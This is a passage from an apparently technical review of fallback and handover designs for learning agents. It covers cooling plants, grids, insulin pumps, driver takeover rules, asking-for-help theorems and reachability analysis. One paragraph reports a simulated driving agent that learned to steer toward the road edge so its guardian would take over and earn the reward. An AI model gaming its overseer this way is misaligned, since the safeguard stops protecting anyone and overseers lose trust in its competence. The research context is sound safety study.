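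Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and the old rules running the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

Google had already used a similar arrangement in its own data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list an automatic switch to a "neutral state" if the AI breaks a safety constraint, a gradual transfer to prevent sudden changes, and a return to the on-site rules whenever operators choose. They don't define the neutral state, which could be any of several rows in the table above. They report average energy savings of around 30%, but this is the company's own figure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning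 For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's system used reinforcement learning, though the fallback would work the same way in either case.

Zhan and colleagues ran a learned policy for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and later all of them. The remaining units stayed on their usual controllers, which adjust each unit according to its own sensors. A gradual rollout gives some protection without switching controllers, since the conventional units can respond if the learned ones cool too little, but this protection ends once the policy controls every unit. The policy improved cooling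 efficiency by 14% to 21% over the usual controllers, and the researchers observed no temperature violations.

Such deployments are still uncommon. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being in its early stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, describes a plan to begin in a real data centre with a "shadow mode", in which the agent computes actions but the existing controller stays in charge. This lets operators compare the two at no risk to the servers. Shadow mode can't show whether the existing controller would cope with a plant that the agent had been running, because the agent never runs it.

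### Power grids, where inaction is the baseline

Researchers train power grid agents in simulators, often for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. An agent can redirect power by changing which lines connect to each other at a substation. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard baseline, a Do-Nothing Agent that never changes the network and scores 0. Generators and protective equipment keep working while the agent does nothing, so this is the last kind of doing nothing listed in the table.

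Doing nothing can become unsafe in an instant. Suppose two parallel power lines each carry 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. An agent can safely leave them alone. But if a storm takes out one line, the other has to carry 120 megawatts. Unless something reduces the load, protective equipment will disconnect that line too, causing a power cut.

One response is to treat inaction as the normal case. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes an earlier agent that used an early-warning mechanism to favour doing nothing. In the cooling plants, by contrast, the agent acts until it runs into trouble. For an overloaded grid, the survey's Greedy Agent might be a better fallback. It simulates each possible change one step ahead and can pick, for example, the one that leaves the busiest line least loaded. The survey finds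 that it gives good results, and that a learned agent that comes close to it is usually quite good. However, because the Greedy Agent looks only one step ahead, it can't guarantee that the grid will stay safe afterwards.

### Insulin pumps

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can make a person lose consciousness. But people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin all the time, and going without it for hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An insulin pump therefore can't use stopping delivery as a lasting fallback, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises a class of controllers that only suspend and resume delivery.

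The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for SmartAdjust, the software in the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, describes a more complex fallback. The software predicts glucose levels and adjusts the dose every five minutes. The FDA doesn't describe it as reinforcement learning, but the fallback would suit a learning agent. If no data arrive from the glucose sensor for 20 minutes, the pump delivers no more than the patient's preprogrammed background dose. It returns to normal automatically when it receives a valid reading. The user can also turn the software off and run the pump on a preset programme, and FDA (2025) material on the pump still lists this manual mode.

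The words "no more than" matter because the pump may be delivering a high dose when the sensor fails. Suppose the background dose is 1 unit an hour, and the software has raised the rate to 2.5 because glucose is high. Repeating the last command would keep delivering 2.5 units an hour with nobody measuring the effect, while the cap lowers the rate to 1. If the pump continued at the higher rate during the 20-minute wait, the patient would still receive half a unit more than the background dose, and insulin keeps working for hours. The recoverable set for this fallback therefore has to account for the insulin already in the body, as the rover's had to account for its speed.

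Missing readings are easier to detect than wrong ones. The FDA warns people who take the drug hydroxyurea not to use SmartAdjust, because the drug can make the sensor read too high, causing the software to give too much insulin. The 20-minute rule doesn't help because the readings keep arriving. According to the trade publication RAPS, the FDA's guidance on automatic medical devices suggests that some of them may need to monitor their sensors for faults and drift so they can switch to backup sensors or a fallback mode.

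A 13-week trial with 240 people had three cases of severe hypoglycaemia and one of ketoacidosis. The FDA's summary doesn't attribute the hypoglycaemia to the automated delivery, and attributes the ketoacidosis to a suspected failure at the infusion site. The trial had no control group and tested the system as a whole, so it can't show how much the fallback contributed. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to show that treatment stays safe when devices lose and regain contact, but doesn't prescribe a particular fallback.

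### Copying the old policy where data are few

The cooling plants switched the whole system back to the old rules, but an agent can also fall back on an old policy for individual actions. This is useful when the agent learns only from records and can't experiment. Simão (2023) points out in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it would be hard to persuade anyone to adopt a learned policy that might do considerably worse than the one in use.

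*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) limits how far a new policy can depart from the old one, called the baseline, according to how often each action appears in the records. If an action appears no more than *N* times in a given state, where *N* is a threshold the designer chooses, the new policy must take that action there with the same probability as the baseline. It may redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with more data.

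Suppose the old policy for a cooling plant chose among three water temperatures in some state, and the records cover 200 visits to that state. The threshold is 50.

| Set-point | Old probability | Times tried | Estimated reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 °F | 0.6 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 44 °F | 0.3 | 60 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 46 °F | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0.1 |

An ordinary learner would always choose 46 °F because of 20 trials that may have been lucky. The new policy keeps the probability of choosing 46 °F at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to the better of the two well-tested settings. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can also drop a rarely tried action if its estimated reward is low. If 46 °F had an estimated reward of 5, the variant would choose 44 °F every time. The variant does better in experiments, but the safety proof applies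 only to the original method.

The proof says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the old one's. *More for Less* (2023) gives the allowed loss as

ζ = 4*V*/(1 − γ) × √((2/*N*) × ln(2*SA* × 2^*S*/δ)) − *G*,

where *V* is the largest possible return, γ is the discount on later rewards, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *G* is the improvement that the records predict. Take a tiny problem with 10 states, 3 actions, *V* = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and leave out *G*. A threshold of 50 gives an allowed loss of about 30, far more than any policy could lose. To bring it down to 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 4.5 million. In practice, designers therefore choose *N* by trial, and the formula doesn't vouch for their choice. Simão reduces the amount of data needed by orders of magnitude for problems in which each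 quantity depends on only a few others.

"Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in the subject. The method protects the average reward, so if the old policy occasionally overheated the servers, the new one may too. It may even overheat them more often if the reward doesn't penalise overheating enough.

The old policy may also be unknown, for instance if people ran the system by judgement. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates it from the records. An old policy that never varies is harder to deal with. If the rules always chose 42 °F in a given state, the records contain no other action there. Every alternative keeps its old probability of zero, so the new policy is the same as the old one.

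Luo and colleagues had nearly this problem, because their old rules were fully deterministic. Networks trained on data from those rules often ignored the proposed action and predicted the outcome from the state alone. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the agent was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules.

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to an agent that learns while acting. The agent takes a weighted average of the learned action and a safe controller's action, with nearly all the weight on the safe controller at first. The weight shifts towards the learned action in states that the agent has visited often. In simulations, this kept training safe even when parameters in the safe controller's model were wrong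 by more than 60%. Averaging suits a heater or a drug dose better than steering, because if one action steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average can steer into it.

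## Handing control to an expert

A person can often handle situations that the designers of an automatic fallback didn't anticipate. For example, a driver knows to proceed when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, even if nobody programmed the car to do so. But people react more slowly than machines, their attention wanders, and one person can't help fifty vehicles at once. A handover is therefore a safe fallback only if the expert can act in time and the agent has something safe to do until then.

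### Three ways to involve an expert

A learning agent can use an expert in at least three ways, which make different demands on the expert. The expert can watch the agent and step in on seeing danger, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. The agent can query the expert when it is unsure and then continue acting, like a junior doctor who checks a dose with a senior colleague. Or the agent can hand over control for the rest of the episode, like a pilot who falls ill and leaves the aircraft to the co-pilot.

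| Arrangement | Competence | Attention | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert takes over on seeing danger | Spot danger early and get out of it | Constant | A direct view of the surroundings and of what the agent is doing | A second or two |
| The agent asks what to do | Know the right action in the state the agent asks about | Only when asked, but somebody must always be on call | Whatever the agent sends | Enough to understand the question and reply |
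| The agent gives up control for good | Finish the task alone | None before the handover, all of it afterwards | Everything needed to carry on, including what the agent has already done | Enough to get ready and take the controls |

If the expert watches the agent and decides when to take over, the agent doesn't need to detect situations it can't handle, so this arrangement suits an agent that has just started learning. It may become less reliable as the agent improves, because an expert who hasn't had to intervene for hours can easily miss the moment when they need to.

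If the agent is responsible for asking for help, the expert can do other work until it asks. But the agent has to detect that it needs help, and it won't ask if it is confidently wrong.

Handing over control permanently makes sense when the agent is unlikely to be useful again soon, as when a self-driving car leaves the only kind of road it can drive on or a language model returns an unfinished task to its user. The expert then has to finish the task, so knowing the right next action is not enough.

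Even an excellent expert can't rescue an agent from a trap state. A slow expert also shrinks the recoverable set, just as the delay in the rover's brakes did. If a person takes 3 seconds to notice the wall and press the brake, a rover moving at 2 m/s needs 8 metres to stop instead of 2.

Most handovers therefore need a second fallback that the agent carries out itself while it waits. The rover could start braking when it calls for help, and would then need only 2 metres again. The person would decide where it goes next, and a slow answer would delay the rover but wouldn't cause a crash.

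### Ten seconds on a motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in unusual detail how an automated lane keeping system hands control to the driver. These systems drive a car on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver can do something else while the system drives but must be ready to take over. The regulation doesn't require a learning agent or rule one out.

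When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a visible signal with a sound or vibration. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

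At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in those 10 seconds. It would travel much farther at the highest speed the regulation allows.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car can't count on having 200 metres of empty road, because at 60 km/h the regulation lets it follow the vehicle in front at only 26.7 metres. It must therefore keep driving properly during the transition, including braking hard if a collision is imminent. The system's first fallback during the wait is to carry on driving, and its second is to stop the car.

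This works well if the reason for the handover is further along the road. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 60 km/h, that means at least 201 metres before the exit. The driver's response makes the journey more convenient, but the car's safety doesn't depend on it.

It works less well if the driving system itself is the problem, because the software has to keep driving for another 10 seconds after requesting a handover. In a severe failure, the regulation allows the system to begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, even though it may then be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements.

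The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and issues the demand within 15 seconds. A driver who faints just after passing the check could be unconscious for 30 seconds before the warning starts, 15 seconds during it, and 10 seconds during the transition. At 60 km/h, the car would drive itself for those 55 seconds and then brake, stopping about 950 metres from where the driver fainted.

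After the manoeuvre, the car must not move off again without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system. Such a rule would have kept the Cruise taxi where it first stopped. The regulation also allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

The regulation has applied since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 to amend the regulation, which would, among other things, require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

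### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car under Regulation 157 would stop before a driver who needed 26 seconds had taken control.

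Drivers who take the wheel in time may still drive badly at first. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), another simulator study, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A car at 60 km/h travels more than half a kilometre in that time. Both experiments are older than the regulation, and people in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so the exact times may not carry over to real roads.

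Under Regulation 157, when a driver responds to a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system switches off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive. A camera can check this more easily than whether the driver has understood, for example, that a lorry ahead is braking.

### How often an agent has to ask

An agent that asks for help could avoid the waiting problem if the expert always answered at once, but it would still have to decide when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with such an expert, called a mentor.

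In each round, the agent sees an input, which describes its situation, and either takes an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what it would do, and the agent does that. Every action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is the product

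μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ*_T*.

Most learning theory adds the scores from each round instead of multiplying them, so a high total can include a catastrophe. An agent with 999 perfect rounds and one certain catastrophe has an average score of 0.999, even though its chance of survival, the product of the scores, is zero.

The agent never observes μ, because in real life one can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's to shrink to zero as *T* grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

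They also assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Taking the mentor's action for input *x*′ at input *x*, instead of the mentor's own action at *x*, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs. Without some assumption like this, the agent could learn nothing about one situation from the mentor's answer in another.

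#### Why asking now and then isn't enough in general

The first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, for any agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, there are environments in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as *T* grows. This holds even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next. The risk is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can switch there without breaking the assumption about similar inputs.

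Suppose *L* = 1 and the agent goes through a million rounds, with 10,000 sections, and can ask at most 1,000 questions. It gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. If it is wrong half the time, it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about *e*^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

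The proof uses more sections than questions but fewer sections than rounds. With only 500 sections, the agent would have enough questions to ask in every one. With a million, each mistake would be so small that even an agent that was wrong in every round would survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

This is a worst-case result, and few real experts behave like the mentor in the proof, whose correct action changes thousands of times without any pattern. An agent can do much better if the mentor follows learnable rules.

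#### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The VC dimension measures this simplicity. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than *c* metres" has VC dimension 1. For any one distance, some of these rules require braking and others don't, but for two distances, no rule requires braking at the longer one and not at the shorter one. The mentor in the first proof requires a class whose VC dimension grows without limit.

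A finite VC dimension is enough only if the inputs are also somewhat spread out, so that an adversary can't pick exactly the most confusing one each time. This condition isn't needed if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite. The Littlestone dimension limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner, even when the adversary chooses every input.

The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each a weight. In a few rounds chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it picks a candidate according to the weights. Before taking the candidate's action, it checks whether the mentor has ever shown it the same action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not.

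The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions in unfamiliar situations keep each mistake small. A mistake in a familiar situation means taking an action that the mentor took somewhere very similar, so by assumption it can't be much more dangerous. The agent defines "similar" more narrowly the longer it expects to run, so the total extra risk approaches zero as runs get longer, even though there are more rounds in which something could go wrong.

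### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the first model, the agent isn't rewarded for getting anything done, and the mentor and the agent face the same inputs. In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent's actions determine what it sees next, and it may be unable to go back. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to this case.

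In a choice called "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Trying an action to find out is useless, because the agent can't come back and use what it learned.

Some earlier theories avoided the problem by comparing the agent with the best it could still do from its present state. By that measure, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent in the same state, lets them act separately, and compares their total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell in the first round while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore falls further behind in every later round.

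Theorem 10, the main result, shows that the agent's average loss per round compared with the mentor goes to zero, as does the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor. The proof shows that an agent's total loss is at most about *T* times its extra risk in the earlier model. Since that risk shrinks as *T* grows, the loss grows more slowly than *T*. The guarantee is about average reward, but it also limits irreversible mistakes. An early mistake that lowers reward in every later round would leave a large average loss, so such mistakes must become rare.

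In practice the agent would have to ask very often. If *n* numbers describe a state, the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)).

Ignoring constants, an agent whose states are each described by one number would ask for help roughly 32,000 times in a million rounds, or 3% of the time. If each state took ten numbers to describe, the agent would ask roughly 530,000 times, and it would need 10⁴⁴ rounds to reduce its rate of asking to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely better than asking every time when *n* is large, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would improve it considerably.

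### What the theorems assume about the mentor

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect. The theorems only guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be reckless. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor is nearly always safe in a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid that application.

The other assumptions are harder to meet with a real person. The mentor must follow one fixed policy, so it has to give the same answer in the same situation even when tired. It must answer every question before the agent has to act, or the agent would need a second fallback. It must also know what to do in every situation where the agent asks, including ones that a competent person would never have got into.

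The agent needs to observe its state completely and measure exactly how far it is from the states it has asked about. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the detector mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, the agent won't ask for help. The agent doesn't need to know the value of *L*, but the assumption about similar states must hold for the way it describes states. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that treated the two as similar would be misleading.

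The results support designing agents to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. To know that a particular handover is safe, engineers would still have to show that the person, the detector and the connection between them work as assumed.

### Experts who step in during training

An expert who watches the agent can protect it without a detector of this kind. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a learning driver such a guardian in the MetaDrive simulator. The guardian was usually another program that the researchers had trained beforehand. It calculated the probability that it would take the agent's proposed action itself, and if that was too low, it took over and demonstrated a better action.

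The agent trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, on 100 simulated road scenes. It had almost no collisions during training, and fewer than the expert had when driving alone. In testing, the agent drove through 50 new scenes without the guardian.

| Driver | Reached the destination | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 86% | 1.26 |
| Agent trained with the guardian | 85% | 0.56 |
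| Best conventional safe-learning method | 65% | 2.21 |
| Agent that only copied recordings of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |

The copying agent had the fewest collisions, partly because it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for the agent trained with the guardian.

An agent can also learn to rely on its guardian. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty for making the guardian step in, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because the guardian would take over and earn the reward. In tests without the guardian, the agent never reached its destination.

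The protection also depends on how good the expert is. Replacing it with experts that finished only 60% or 30% of their drives led to more collisions during training. The researchers prove that the expected number of failures, with later ones counting less, is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γ*K*/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the highest chance that the expert takes an unsafe action in any one step, γ is the discount, η is the lowest probability at which the expert accepts the agent's action, and *K* reflects how many actions it accepts. An expert driving alone has a bound of ε/(1 − γ). With η = 0.05, the guarded agent's bound is more than 21 times as high, so the theorem promises much less than the experiment delivered.

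In a small additional trial on a single map, a person with a steering wheel replaced the expert program. The agent trained for 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of driving, with about 6 collisions, and then completed 90% of its test drives. A conventional method needed 185,000 steps to reach 94% and had about 450 collisions. The trial doesn't show whether a person could do this job for the weeks that a harder task might take.

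More recently, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms on tasks such as inserting computer parts and fitting a timing belt. An operator watched and corrected the arm by hand when it went wrong. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the arms succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as arms trained only by imitation. But the operator stepped in mainly to help the arm learn, so the high success rates aren't evidence that a person would catch every dangerous movement.

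### One operator for many vehicles

These experiments had one expert for each agent. A driverless taxi company can't afford that, and usually doesn't need it. Suppose a company runs fifty vehicles, and each needs two minutes of help every two hours. Together they need 100 minutes of help every 120 minutes, which occupies 0.83 operators on average.

One operator would be busy 83% of the time, and vehicles would often queue. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 10 minutes. With two operators, the average wait falls to about 25 seconds and three out of four vehicles get help immediately, so two look like enough.

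The formula assumes that the vehicles run into trouble independently. If something affects all fifty at the same time, they need 100 minutes of help in total, which takes two operators 50 minutes, and the last vehicles wait 48 minutes before anyone starts to help them. Clearing the queue in 10 minutes would take ten operators, who would be idle more than 90% of the time on an ordinary day.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure cut off about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in the street, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals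 that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some of the answers and added to the congestion.

The backlog fits the pattern in the calculation, but Waymo's account doesn't include the staffing numbers and waiting times needed to check the size of the effect. It does show that the cars could handle most of the junctions without help. Requesting confirmation was a precaution that caused little trouble when a single light failed, but it became a problem when hundreds of cars did it at once.

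Hiring enough operators for the worst day is only one solution. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars all have the same question, such as whether the lights are out, an operator can answer it once in two minutes instead of spending 100 minutes answering the cars one by one. Fifty different obstructions would still need separate answers.

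The designers also have to choose the second fallback for the longest wait the car might face rather than the average one. Stopping at a junction for 25 seconds is a nuisance, but a car that may have to wait 48 minutes should first get out of the traffic, if it can do so safely without help.

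## Working out the states from which a fallback is safe

A car that may wait 48 minutes for an operator has to check whether it can pull over safely from its current state. It can if that state is in the recoverable set for pulling over. Before an agent relies on a fallback, engineers have to calculate this set or at least find a way to test whether a state belongs to it.

Kim and colleagues define the set for a fallback π with three ingredients: the set *C* of states that are harmless in themselves, a terminal set *S*₀ inside *C* that the fallback never leaves once it is there, and a length of time *T*. If φₜ(*x*) is the state the system reaches when the fallback has run for a time *t* from state *x*, the recoverable set is

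*R* = {*x* : φₜ(*x*) is in *C* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and φ_*T*(*x*) is in *S*₀}.

For the rover, *C* is every position short of the wall, *S*₀ is standing still, and *T* is the time allowed for braking.

With *T* = 0 the set is just *S*₀. Allowing more time or using a better fallback enlarges it. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which concerns robots moving among hidden obstacles, lists lane-keeping and steering towards a recovery area as practical fallbacks. The agent may only go where the fallback can rescue it, so a larger set gives it more to learn from. The largest possible set contains every state that isn't a trap.

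### A gas turbine that hums

The gas turbine simulation that Hans and colleagues used to test their method is small enough to work through completely. Burning more fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel *f*, between 0 and 1, and the humming *h*. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05. The new humming *h*′ and the reward *r* then depend on the new fuel *f*′:

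*h*′ = max(2*f*′*h*, *f*′/5)

*r* = 4*f*′² − ((*h*′ − *f*′/5)/5)²

Humming grows when the fuel level is above 0.5 and fades when it is below 0.5, but never falls below a fifth of the fuel level. A reward below −1 is fatal. The hand-written fallback, which represents a cautious controller the plant already has, raises the fuel level if it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise.

The figures below come from applying these equations step by step and don't appear in the paper. At fuel 0.9 and humming 1.0, the turbine's reward is about 3.2, far above −1. The table shows what happens if the fallback takes over in this state, and if it takes over at the same fuel with humming 0.7.

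| Step | Fuel | Humming (from 1.0) | Reward | Humming (from 0.7) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 2.80 | 1.19 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.08 | 1.63 | 2.86 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5.71 | 0.72 | 4.00 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 7.43 | −0.44 | 5.20 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 8.91 | −1.65 (fatal) | 6.24 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 0.55 | | | 6.86 | −0.61 |
| 8 | 0.50 | | | 6.86 | −0.83 |
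| 9 | 0.45 | | | 6.18 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 0.40 | | | 4.94 | −0.30 |

The fallback lowers the fuel step by step, but the humming keeps growing until the fuel is down to 0.5. If the humming starts at 1.0, that is too late. If it starts at 0.7, the reward falls no lower than −0.83. The turbine then settles into a small cycle that is its equivalent of a resting state, with the fuel alternating between 0.40 and 0.45 and the humming between 0.08 and 0.09.

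At fuel 0.5, the reward stays at or above −1 only if the humming is at most 7.17. The humming grows by a factor of 9.8 as fuel falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the limit at fuel 0.9 is about 7.17 / 9.8 = 0.73.

No other policy does better from there. The fuel can fall by only 0.05 a step, and the humming grows at every fuel level above 0.5, so lowering the fuel as fast as possible gives the least humming when it reaches 0.5. A turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 1.0 is therefore in a trap state, despite its reward of 3.2.

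With a worse fallback, the agent could earn much less reward. If the fallback left the fuel unchanged, then at any fuel level above 0.5 the humming would grow until it was fatal, so the recoverable set would contain no state with fuel above 0.5. An agent confined to that set could never earn more than 1.0 per step, while the best policy for this turbine averages 1.166.

Even with the good fallback, an agent that starts at low fuel cannot reach some of the safe states at high fuel, because humming builds up as the fuel increases. A turbine that climbs as quietly as possible reaches fuel 0.85 with humming 0.98, below the limit of 1.24 at that fuel level. One more increase would take it to fuel 0.90 with humming 1.76, far above the limit of 0.73 there, so 0.85 is the highest fuel level such an agent can safely try.

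### What the turbine experiments found

The agent in Hans and colleagues' experiments isn't given the equations, so it uses the data it has collected to estimate the lowest reward that would follow if it took each action and then let the fallback run. This estimate indicates whether the action leads into the recoverable set. The agent explores outwards in stages, trying every action that looks safe in its starting state, then every such action in the states it has just found, and so on.

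One experiment used the hand-written fallback, and the other used a fallback learned from a teacher's record of 324 transitions. Both agents explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, but the agent with the learned fallback explored less. According to Hans and colleagues, this was because the record was short. The resulting fallback let the reward fall lower than it had to, so the agent rejected some actions that a better fallback could have recovered from. Under the definition, a worse fallback should lead to less exploration, but the experiments don't isolate this effect because the agents also differed in how they grouped states and planned routes.

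Exploring a smaller area did little harm to the final policies. One learning method reached the optimal average of 1.166 with data from either experiment. Another reached 1.164 with the hand-written fallback's data and 1.132 with the learned one's. However, the turbine is deterministic and has only two state variables, fewer than most machines.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the recoverable set for the best possible fallback. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and a disturbance, such as wind, tries to cause it. A version for discrete time steps works like this:

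1. Give every state *x* a score ℓ(*x*) that is positive if the state is harmless and zero or negative if it is a failure. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice.
2. Lay a grid over the state space and set *V*(*x*) = ℓ(*x*) at every point.
3. Go back one time step by replacing each *V*(*x*) with min(ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(*x*′)), where *u* is the controller's action, *d* is the disturbance, and *x*′ is the state they lead to.
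4. Repeat until the calculation covers the required length of time or the values stop changing.

If the final *V*(*x*) is positive, the controller can keep the system out of failure from *x* whatever the disturbance does within its limits. Otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure. The calculation also produces the fallback, which takes the action with the highest *V* in each state. Replacing the maximum over *u* with an existing fallback's action gives the recoverable set for that fallback.

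The method needs a model of how the system moves, limits on the disturbance, and a lot of memory. A grid with 51 points per variable has 2,601 points for two variables, 6.8 million for four, and 46 trillion for eight. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a four-variable problem on such a grid in 0.22 seconds with one workstation graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of points, six variables would take about 10 minutes and eight about 17 days. Storing one copy of the eight-variable values would take about 180 terabytes.

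Four variables can only describe a position and a velocity in the plane. The speed of the calculation still matters, because engineers have usually calculated the set once, over minutes or hours, and looked up the answers while the robot was running. The stored answers are wrong if the wind or the obstacles change. Weekly and Bayen can recalculate a three-variable set about 100 times a second, but they say of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants".

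A neural network can approximate *V* without a grid. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) mentions a family of reachability-based networks tested with up to 16 variables. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested a network with up to 80 variables, on an artificial problem whose correct answer is easy to calculate. The network accepted about 2% of the states it should have rejected. On a simulated quadrotor with 13 variables, it accepted only 0.14% of the states from which the learned policy failed, but rejected about 20% of those from which the policy succeeded.

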